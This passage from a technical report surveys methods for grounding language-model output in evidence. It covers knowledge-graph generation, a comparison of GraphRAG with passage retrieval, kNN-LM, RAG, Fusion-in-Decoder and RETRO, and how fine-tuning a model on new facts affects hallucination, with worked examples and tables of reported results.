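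Suppose "volcano" is in the input and the triple linking it to "lava" has a relevance of 0.9. Then "lava" scores $0.5\times1+0.9=1.4$. If a triple linking "lava" to "substance" has a relevance of 0.6, "substance" scores $0.5\times1.4+0.6=1.3$. After two hops, GRF converts the scores into probabilities. It repeats the calculation for every token, because $h_t$ changes as the text grows.

Most words in a sentence are not concepts worth copying from a graph. A gate $g_t$, also computed from $h_t$, therefore sets the balance between the graph and GPT-2's ordinary vocabulary:

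$$P(y_t)=g_t\,P_{\text{graph}}(y_t)+(1-g_t)\,P_{\text{GPT-2}}(y_t)$$

In one example, the input contains "adopt" and "puppy". The first hop favours related verbs, the second ranks "play" highest, and the gate gives the graph a weight of 0.64. During training on human-written text, the gate learns when to copy, and the model learns to give higher relevance scores to triples on paths from the input to concepts in that text.

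Ji, Ke and colleagues tested GRF on three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, writing an event that connects two observations, and explaining why a false statement makes no sense. They compared it with GPT-2 fine-tuned on each task, and with a version first trained on the sentences from which ConceptNet was built. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text in sequences of up to two words for story endings and up to four for the other two tasks.

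| Task | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | GPT-2 with commonsense training | GRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining false statements | 15.63 | 15.55 | 17.19 |
| Connecting two observations | 9.80 | 9.62 | 11.62 |
| Ending a story | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.0 |

Training on the commonsense sentences made little difference, although they contain mostly the same knowledge as the graph. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of outputs per task. They found GRF's text more reasonable than fine-tuned GPT-2's in 45% to 56% of cases and less reasonable in 19% to 21%. On the task of connecting observations, removing the spreading scores lowered BLEU from 11.62 to 10.67, and removing the network that computes concept vectors lowered it to 11.10.

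None of these tests measured hallucination. To explain what is wrong with "Coke is made of alcohol", GRF generated "Coke is made from corn", which is at best a loose reference to corn syrup. The gate can copy a relevant concept from the graph, but GPT-2 still generates the words around it, and those words determine what the sentence means.

### Linking a conversation to the graph

Ji, Liu and colleagues designed RHO to reduce hallucination. It uses BART rather than GPT-2, and its test conversations come with the triples that each reply should draw on. RHO writes these triples into the prompt and also gives the model vectors learned from the graph.

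To do this, it needs entity linking, which matches a mention in the text to the right entity in the graph. The tokens "X", "-", "Men" and "2", for example, all belong to the entity *X-Men 2*. RHO learns a vector for every entity and relation with a method called TransE, which adjusts them until the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{X-Men 2}}+\mathbf{r}_{\text{directed by}}\approx\mathbf{e}_{\text{Bryan Singer}}$$

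RHO adds an entity's vector to the usual vector of each token that mentions the entity. It then adds a weighted mixture of all the supplied triples, giving more weight to those most relevant to that token. The model therefore receives information about the entity's other connections whenever the entity is mentioned.

BART then produces several candidate replies, and a separate model, the reranker, chooses between them. The reranker walks through the graph from entity to entity. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that its walk would follow the supplied triples, given the conversation and that reply. It picks the candidate with the highest probability, on the assumption that a faithful reply should help identify the triples it was based on.

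Human judges checked 100 replies from each system against the conversation and the triples. The baselines used Neural Path Hunter, which replaces wrong entities in finished replies.

| System | Contradicted or unsupported replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter | 27.33% |
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 25.00% |
| RHO without reranking | 19.33% |
| RHO | 18.33% |

The paper's headline reduction of 32.93% is the relative fall from 27.33% to 18.33%, or nine percentage points. Part of that fall comes from using BART instead of GPT-2. In the fairer comparison, where both systems use BART, the fall is 6.67 points. Reranking contributed only one point. Most of the improvement came from fewer claims that the judges could not check against the evidence, while contradictions fell only slightly.

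In one conversation, the evidence was that Judy Davis starred in *The Ref*. RHO correctly named the film, but the GPT-2 system named *The Referendum* and *The Golden Compass* instead.

### Where graphs help and where they fail

Triples suit exact names and dates because each is stored in its own field. They are more useful still for questions that take several steps. To find another film by the director of *X-Men 2*, a system can follow the graph from *X-Men 2* to Bryan Singer and then to *Superman Returns*. A search based on the question could easily miss a passage about *Superman Returns*, because the passage may never mention *X-Men 2*. Combining triples this way used to require a formal query language, but language models can now run the search, and *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) provides recorded searches for training them.

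But a graph can only supply facts that someone has put into it. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) notes that Wikidata's coverage is uneven, with a long tail of low-quality entries. In one of RHO's test conversations, the user asked for the genre of *Windtalkers*, but the only triple gave its star, Nicolas Cage. RHO replied that it was a science-fiction film, although it is a war film.

The effect of a gap in the evidence depends on where it is. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of triples from the evidence for 1,050 questions. Removing triples near the answer did the most damage. Removing those around the entity in the question often made no difference, and sometimes helped.

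A model can try to fill a gap in the graph from its parametric knowledge, but this is unreliable. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, studied questions on graphs with triples deleted at random. When a model supplied the missing facts from memory, only 3% to 14% of its additions matched the deleted triples. A system that required support from a passage raised this to 15% to 21%, but 24% to 50% of the triples it rejected were correct. Text support is a poor test of truth here because 76% to 96% of the correct additions had no supporting passage in the collection.

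Entity linking can also go wrong, since people rarely use the exact names in a graph. *Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) describes a Microsoft customer-support system that matches "M365 Business Basic" to "Microsoft 365 Business Basic" if the similarity between their vectors is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too low, the system might also accept Microsoft 365 Business Standard, and the reply would then give that product's price, which was $15 a month, instead of the correct $7.20.

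Even with the right entities, a reply can put them in a false relation. The reply that named Patrick Stewart as the director of *X-Men 2* makes this claim:

(X-Men 2, directed by, Patrick Stewart)

Suppose a model replies that Patrick Stewart directed X-Men 2, and the evidence contains both (X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer) and (X-Men 2, starred actors, Patrick Stewart). A check that only looks for names will pass the reply, because the film and Stewart both appear in the evidence. To catch the error, the check has to look up the subject and relation together, which returns Singer.

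RHO's results show that checking the names in a reply establishes little about whether its content is supported. Of the entities named in RHO's replies, 98.53% appeared in the triples or the conversation, yet the judges still found unsupported or contradicted content in 18.33% of the replies they read.

### Comparing graphs with passages

Most document collections do not come with a graph, so GraphRAG systems have a language model extract entities and relations from the documents in advance. This step can lose information. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a triple may omit its surrounding context. But a system can also use the graph only to find passages and then give the model the original text. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) separates using a graph to find evidence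 from using it to present evidence, since presenting the same evidence as a graph cannot add facts that the search missed.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful comparisons. It used the same documents, passage length and answering model throughout, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the graphs. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and on two sets of questions that need several.

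| Evidence given to the model | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from dense retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Entities, relations and summaries of related groups | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Passages found through the graph | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

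Triples alone did badly, largely because the graphs were incomplete and contained only about 65% of the answer entities. Using the graphs to find passages worked much better and gave a modest advantage on questions that need several facts.

Some of the graph methods' advantage came from giving the model more text. On MultiHop-RAG, the method with entities, relations and summaries supplied 9,770 tokens per question, against 3,631 for ordinary passages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.17% with the graph method and 65.77% with passages. When Han and colleagues added passages until the lengths were similar, the score with passages rose to 71.01%. The graph method still did better on questions about the order of events (49.06% against 43.74%), but worse on questions that required inferring an entity.

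Graph methods were also more likely to answer when they should have abstained. MultiHop-RAG includes questions that its documents cannot answer. The 8B model correctly abstained on 96.0% of these when given ordinary passages, 85.7% when given passages found through the graph, and 19.3% when given only high-level summaries.

In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) report a far larger advantage for graphs. With a single search, the graph methods beat dense retrieval by an average of 27.23 points on three sets of multi-step questions, but by only 0.47 points on simpler ones. The advantage on multi-step questions remained large when a model could search repeatedly. However, they built the graphs from the documents supplied with each question, while dense retrieval searched all of Wikipedia. The graph scores were also the best of five methods on each test. The experiment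 therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the graph itself.

Graph searches can also bring in more irrelevant material. A question about the effects of climate change might lead through weak links to passages on economic policy. *LinearRAG* (2025) found that graph methods retrieved somewhat more of the needed evidence than ordinary retrieval, but their context relevance was lower, at 36.86% to 54.61% against 62.87%. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) compared nine set-ups and also found that retrieving more did not improve answers proportionally.

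Recent work has not shown that either passages or graphs are better overall, and *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (November 2026) still describes the results as mixed and dependent on the task. Preparation time is a reason to start with passages. Han and colleagues took 135 seconds to prepare the MultiHop-RAG documents for ordinary retrieval and between 5,560 and 7,702 seconds for two graph methods. In a test of five systems at a scientific facility, *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) found the highest hallucination rate, 11.3%, in a graph system with no self-correction step. Adding that step gave the best score for finding essential information, but the advantage was not statistically significant. The paper recommends investing in a good reranker first.

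## Combining several passages inside the model

When a prompt contains several passages or triples, the model processes them as one long text. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed four other ways of combining evidence: kNN-LM, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), Fusion-in-Decoder and RETRO. These methods change either the model or the probabilities it produces, and they differ in how easily a reply can mix up facts from different passages.

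### kNN-LM

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, build a very large store of examples by running a trained language model once over a collection of documents. For every token, they save the token and the vector that the model computes for the text before it.

When the model generates text, it computes the same kind of vector, $f(x)$, for the text so far, $x$. The system finds the 1,024 stored vectors $k_i$ closest to it. Their next tokens $v_i$ then vote on the next token $y$, and closer matches count for more:

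$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\propto\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}\exp\big(-d(k_i,f(x))\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The system mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "1977" a probability of 0.1, and the stored examples give it 0.8. With $\lambda=0.25$, the final probability is $0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.1=0.275$.

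The method assumes that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting what follows them. An English speaker knows that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuations, even if they can't name a Dickens novel.

kNN-LM needs no training, but it stores a vector for every token. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, put the storage for GPT-2 small at nearly 500 GB for WikiText-103, which has only about 100 million tokens. They also compared kNN-LM with In-Context RALM, which prepends a passage to the text. On WikiText-103, kNN-LM lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity from 24.89 to 15.62, against 18.46 for In-Context RALM. With GPT-2 XL the two methods were almost equal, at 11.30 and 11.21.

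Although kNN-LM lowers perplexity, *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that it does not improve generated text and can even make it worse. Some of the perplexity improvement may have little to do with the stored text, since *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of it without retrieval by combining two of the model's internal representations.

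kNN-LM is also weak for grounding because the model never takes the stored documents as input. Retrieval only adjusts the probabilities of the next token, and a sentence about one person's birth can easily resemble a sentence about another's, so the adjustment may favor the wrong person's details.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation". People now use it for almost any system that gives retrieved text to a language model, but the original design was more specific. It used DPR as the retriever and BART as the generator, and BART read the question together with one passage at a time. The system therefore had to combine the separate predictions from each passage.

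The retriever gives each passage $z$ a weight $p_\eta(z\mid x)$, based on how well it matches the input $x$. RAG-Sequence uses these weights to average the probabilities of whole replies:

$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token averages at every token instead:

$$p_{\text{Tok}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i}\sum_{z}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

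Both sums cover only the top few passages, and $p_\theta$ is BART's probability for the next token. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product. In RAG-Sequence, a reply is likely only if at least one passage makes all of it likely, while in RAG-Token each token can draw on a different passage.

Lewis and colleagues trained BART and DPR's query encoder together on pairs of questions and answers, with no labels showing which passage was right. If a passage makes the correct answer more likely, training increases its weight. Training the query encoder improved accuracy. When the retriever was frozen, RAG-Sequence's accuracy on the Natural Questions development set fell from 44.0% to 41.2%. They kept the passage encoder fixed because changing it would have meant recomputing the vectors for all 21 million stored Wikipedia passages.

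Since the passages are separate from the model, an operator can update them without training the model further. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was 12% or lower.

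RAG still relies partly on BART's parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. These answers are factual, but the retrieved passages may not support them.

### A worked example of mixed-up facts

Combining passages token by token can be useful. Given the word "Hemingway", RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue that named two of his novels, drawing mainly on one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. But when the passages are about different people, it risks mixing up facts about them.

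Suppose a user asks about a former Arsenal forward without making clear which one. The retriever returns a passage about Thierry Henry (born in 1977, from France) with a weight of 0.6 and a passage about Dennis Bergkamp (born in 1969, from the Netherlands) with a weight of 0.4. Given either passage, BART assigns a probability of 0.9 to that player's birth year and 0.05 to the other player's, and does the same for the country. For simplicity, each fact is one token, and the choice of year doesn't affect the choice of country.

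The false combination "1977, Netherlands" then has this probability under RAG-Sequence:

$$0.6\times0.9\times0.05+0.4\times0.05\times0.9=0.045$$

RAG-Token averages the passages for the year, and then again for the country:

$$(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.05)\times(0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.9)=0.56\times0.39\approx0.22$$

The same calculation gives all four combinations:

| Reply | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
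|---|---|---|
| 1977, France (Henry) | 0.487 | 0.314 |
| 1969, Netherlands (Bergkamp) | 0.326 | 0.152 |
| 1977, Netherlands (neither) | 0.045 | 0.218 |
| 1969, France (neither) | 0.045 | 0.218 |

RAG-Token gives the two false combinations a total probability of about 0.44, compared with 0.09 for RAG-Sequence, because it returns to the original passage weights after every token. Once the reply contains "1977", the year is about 96% likely to have come from the Henry passage, but RAG-Token still gives the Bergkamp passage a weight of 0.4 when it chooses the country. RAG-Sequence scores the whole reply against each passage, so it in effect takes the year into account.

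A real generator conditions on the year it has just written, and training may make it more likely to choose a matching country, so the actual risk could be smaller. RAG-Sequence can also fail, because even if the user meant Henry, it gives a probability of 0.326 to a reply that is consistently about Bergkamp.

### Fusion-in-Decoder

RAG's generator never sees two passages at once, which makes it hard to answer a question that needs facts from both. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, address this with Fusion-in-Decoder, or FiD. It uses T5, a model with two parts: an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which generates the output from those vectors. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with its title and the question. FiD then joins all the resulting vectors into one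 long sequence for the decoder. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) writes this compactly as

$$a=D\big([E(\tilde p_1);\dots;E(\tilde p_n)]\big)$$

where $\tilde p_i$ is a passage with its title and the question, $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the decoder and $a$ is the answer. The order of the passages makes no difference, because the encoder does not record their positions in the list.

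Separate encoding also saves computation. In these models, an operation called attention passes information between every pair of tokens in an input. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each. Encoding them as a single text of 25,000 tokens would involve 625 million pairs. Encoding them separately involves 6.25 million, a hundred times fewer.

Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA. The larger FiD model, with 770 million parameters, answered 51.4% of the Natural Questions test set correctly, compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence.

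FiD stores the same kind of passage collection as RAG. Training changes T5's weights but not the retriever. The decoder selects which vectors to use for each token, without explicit passage weights. It can therefore combine related facts from several passages, but the design does not prevent it from combining Henry's birth year with Bergkamp's country.

### RETRO

RAG and FiD add retrieval to a model after pretraining. RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, also uses retrieval during pretraining. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it uses a frozen BERT model to find similar chunks in a database and retrieves each one with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. A small encoder turns the retrieved text into vectors, which the main model uses to predict the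 next chunk.

The main model reads these vectors through extra layers of cross-attention, a form of attention in which one text draws on another. If $h$ is the model's vector for the current token and the rows of $E_u$ are the vectors for the text retrieved after chunk $u$, a simplified version of the calculation is

$$\mathrm{CA}(h,E_u)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(E_uKQ^{\top}h\big)^{\top}E_uV$$

The model learns the matrices $K$, $Q$ and $V$. The softmax turns the match between $h$ and each retrieved token into weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds the weighted average of the retrieved vectors to $h$. Because the retrieved text changes the model's internal state, the model can process it further before choosing a token, which kNN-LM cannot do.

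RETRO predicts the opening tokens of a text almost entirely without evidence because retrieval starts only after the first chunk. For question answering, Borgeaud and colleagues added padding so the answer would begin just as the retrieved passages became available.

RETRO can be trained from scratch, but it takes less compute to freeze an existing model and train only the new encoder and cross-attention layers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these made up less than 10% of the weights, and training them took 3% as many tokens as pretraining. RETRO also needs much less storage than kNN-LM because it keeps one vector per chunk rather than one per token. Borgeaud and colleagues needed 215 GB to index 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, compared with 15 TB for kNN-LM. Their full database of 1.75 trillion tokens took 93 TB.

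With that database, a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters predicted text better than the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test documents. Some of RETRO's gains come from copying, because parts of the test documents also appear in the database. On Natural Questions, RETRO scored 45.5% with passages from DPR, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval, but it scored below FiD. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO relied less than FiD on the retrieved text, and suggested looking for ways to increase that reliance.

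### What human judges found

A model that answers short questions accurately may still add false details to a longer reply. Shuster and colleagues had people judge 100 replies from each of several systems, on *Wizard of Wikipedia* topics absent from the training data. All the systems used BART. One of them, FiD-RAG, is Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever already trained as part of a RAG system. For each reply, the judges saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and the evidence behind it, and the retrieved document that shared the most words with the system's reply. They could mark a reply "unclear" if they could not tell whether it was accurate.

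| System | Passages | Some false content | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

With about 100 replies per system, the margin of error is roughly six points either way for a result near 10% and about eight for a result near 20%. The benefit of retrieval is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token is in the direction the Henry and Bergkamp example suggests, but it could be due to chance.

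The rise from 7.9% to 19.8% when FiD-RAG received more passages is harder to dismiss. RAG-Token also did worse with 25 passages than with five, although that difference on its own is within the margin of error. More passages improved RAG-Token's perplexity but lowered its Knowledge F1, which measures word overlap with the evidence the human wizard used.

Retrieval may also have made the conversation duller. Engagingness fell from 85.5% to 71.2% with RAG-Sequence, which is probably a real drop, and to 78.0% with FiD-RAG, which could be chance. Shuster and colleagues attribute the slight drops to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text.

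The judges were researchers from the lab that ran the study. They were well equipped to check facts, but they may have expected certain systems to do best, and ordinary users may find different things engaging. These concerns matter more for the small differences between retrieval systems than for the drop from 68.2%. The judges also looked for false content, so a true claim that no passage supports would not count against a system.

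### Why most systems now prepend passages

The name RAG is still used for systems that no longer follow the original design. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a typical system as splitting documents into chunks, computing their vectors, ranking the results and generating a reply. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes RAG as a way to add knowledge to a model without changing its parameters. The selected passages usually go into the prompt together, and the model does not make a separate prediction for each one.

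Developers prepend passages to the prompt mainly because it is convenient. FiD and the original RAG need a model with a separate encoder and further training, and RETRO needs new layers. Prepending needs none of these, so a developer can switch to a newer model without training anything. Longer context windows also removed much of the need to encode passages separately. FiD's 25,000 tokens of passages would have far exceeded GPT-2's context window, but they take up less than a fifth of a 131,072-token window.

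Prepending passages to the input does not prevent the model from mixing up facts, because it can draw on every passage at every token, as FiD's decoder can. An instruction to keep different people's details separate may help, but it does not change how the model combines passages.

### The return of built-in memory

Cao and colleagues recently replaced kNN-LM's enormous datastore with a small second model, Memory Decoder, trained to reproduce the probabilities that kNN-LM's search would give. The system runs it alongside the main model and mixes their predictions. With a Memory Decoder of 124 million parameters, GPT-2 small reached a perplexity of 13.36, better than the 15.62 it reached with kNN-LM's datastore. In a test with a newer model, Memory Decoder took 1.28 times as long as the model alone, compared with 1.51 times for In-Context RALM and 2.17 times for kNN-LM.

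*Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a memory with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding it to a 410-million-parameter model raised the average score on 17 tests from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the 37.24 of a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. Pairing models with memories of equal size raised scores on HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise hallucinations, but slightly lowered them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

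*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which builds memory into the model as a large table of learned vectors. The model uses the last few tokens to look up vectors, and a gate reduces a vector's influence when it does not fit the context. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than a model of the same size without it, and 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks.

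Memory Decoder and Engram both store knowledge in learned parameters, so under this report's definitions that knowledge is parametric rather than evidence. Readers therefore cannot check a claim against a source passage, and operators cannot correct an outdated fact by replacing a document.

MemT 1.0, an open model family from the Chinese company MemTensor, instead stores information from a conversation in a built-in memory of fixed size. It updates this memory after each turn, so it does not have to reread the whole history. Yang Liang (2026), in *MemTensor releases and open-sources MemT 1.0*, reports that the memory takes about 40 MiB for a history of 256,000 tokens, compared with 5.06 GiB for the conventional method. MemT 1.0's average score on 11 memory tests was about the same as that of systems that retrieve text. A larger version followed in November 2026, but according to Yang Liang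 (2026), in *MemTensor and Nvidia launch MemT-1.0-Pro*, some text retrieval systems still do better on very long histories when the task requires a lot of detailed evidence.

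## Training new facts into the model's weights

Instead of supplying evidence for each reply, a developer can train the model further to store the facts in its weights. The system then needs neither a retriever nor passages in the prompt. But models learn new facts slowly this way, and learning them can make a model worse at stating facts it could already state.

### Ways of adding facts by training

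Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, usually on a small and specific dataset. To add facts, a developer can use question-answer pairs, such as "When was Thierry Henry born?" with the answer "1977". Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the answer a high probability after the question. As *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns, these pairs also teach the model what an answer should look like, so a better score afterwards may not mean that it has learned more facts. (Developers also fine-tune models to stay with the evidence they are given, but that teaches a behaviour rather than facts.)

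Continued pretraining trains the model on ordinary documents, using the same next-token prediction as the original pretraining. Developers usually change the weights less at each step than before, and mix in some general text, so that the model forgets less. If the documents state each fact only once, developers can have another language model rewrite them many times and train on all the versions.

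Any of this training can change all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Researchers tried adapters for adding facts to BERT, according to *FineTuneBench* (2024). In LoRA, a widely used kind, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, which the model adds to one of its existing weight matrices $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 768 × 768, a common size in GPT-2 small, it holds 589,824 numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter holds 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. LoRA tends to preserve more of the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning does, but the model also learns less of the new subject.

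### What happens when the facts are new to the model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects its recall of old ones. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions based on Wikidata triples, such as "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer "Hubbard County".

They began by measuring which answers the model could already give. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four different sample questions and answers. With each prompt they collected one greedy answer, for which the model always takes the most probable token, and 16 answers with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts:

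| Category | Correct answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answers, but at least one random one | 17% |
| Unknown | None | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions. Each set had the same mix of question types, but the share of unknown facts varied from none to all. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the training examples did not contain their answers. If test accuracy fell, the model had become worse at stating facts from its pretraining. The researchers call this hallucination, so the word here means a false answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning. The test doesn't show whether the fact has gone from the weights or the model fails to produce it.

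The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly but did worse on the test. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. When all were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

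The relationship was close to a straight line. If $N$ is the number of training questions, and $K$ and $U$ are the numbers of known and unknown ones that the model has learned so far, test accuracy in per cent is roughly

$$36.9+7.3\,\frac{K}{N}-8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. This formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

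A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could have explained the result. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. At the peak, removing them made almost no difference, but after 50 passes the models trained without them did clearly better. The harm therefore comes from learning the unknown facts, and a developer can mostly avoid it by stopping early. Stopping early is useful for teaching a style or a task, but it is little help to someone who wants to add facts, because the model has not yet learned most of them.

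Fine-tuning was better at helping the model state facts it already half knew. Training only on maybe-known facts gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. When the answers to unknown training questions were replaced with "I don't know", the model answered 55.6% to 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training did not reduce accuracy. However, it gave fewer right answers overall, about 36% of all questions (61.8% of 58.7%).

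These results come from one model and very short answers. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the same four categories with two newer models, which they trained with LoRA on only maybe-known facts. Even so, 21% of the highly known facts in Qwen2-7B and 14% of those in LLaMA3-8B dropped to a lower category, although some of this movement is chance variation between tests. Other facts moved up, including some that had been unknown. They added these to a second round of training, along with a sample of highly known facts to limit forgetting, and report that the model acquired 24% more knowledge.

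### Which old facts suffer

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated the kinds of fact that Gekhman and colleagues had mixed. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the facts about 2,000 of these people, and left the other 1,000 unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the known people, swapping in unknown people for one type of fact at a time.

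When the training facts about birth years were unknown, accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other three types also fell by more than half when that type's training facts were unknown. Types whose training facts stayed known lost at most 3.2 points. Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

The overall share of unknown facts mattered less than whether each type of fact included any known examples. A small number of unknown birth years did much more damage when the training set contained no known birth years. Developers who must add new facts of a particular type should therefore include known facts of the same type.

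Dang and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words around it. When they penalised changes in attention during training, the model made fewer errors, which suggests that the shift in attention is a cause of the errors. The shift also explains why errors spread between questions with similar wording. In a test with reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that used nearly the same words to ask something different, but by 6.7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words.

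Their remedy is to save some known facts for the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples in with the rest worked less well. But the test measured recall of old facts, so it doesn't show how many new ones the model kept.

Continued pretraining carries the same risk. Dang and colleagues trained on the questions and answers strung together as ordinary text. Unknown birth years lowered accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0% in a short run, and from 81.7% to 13.0% with ten times as much data. They conclude that the damage depends on the number of updates to the weights, which is a problem because learning a new fact takes many updates.

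### Why one wording is not enough

A model can also memorise a document and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied at MIT and worked for Meta.

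They trained models with nearly the same design as GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies, so no fact could have come from anywhere else. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models reproduced the training text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were dates of birth, which always came straight after the name. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the data.

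Varying the text made the facts usable:

| Biographies of each person in training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in the same sentence order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. With one version per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had learned which employer followed a particular birthday, city, university and subject, but had not linked the employer to Anya's name, which is all that a question about her employer gives. With five varied versions per person, the classifiers could predict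 all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

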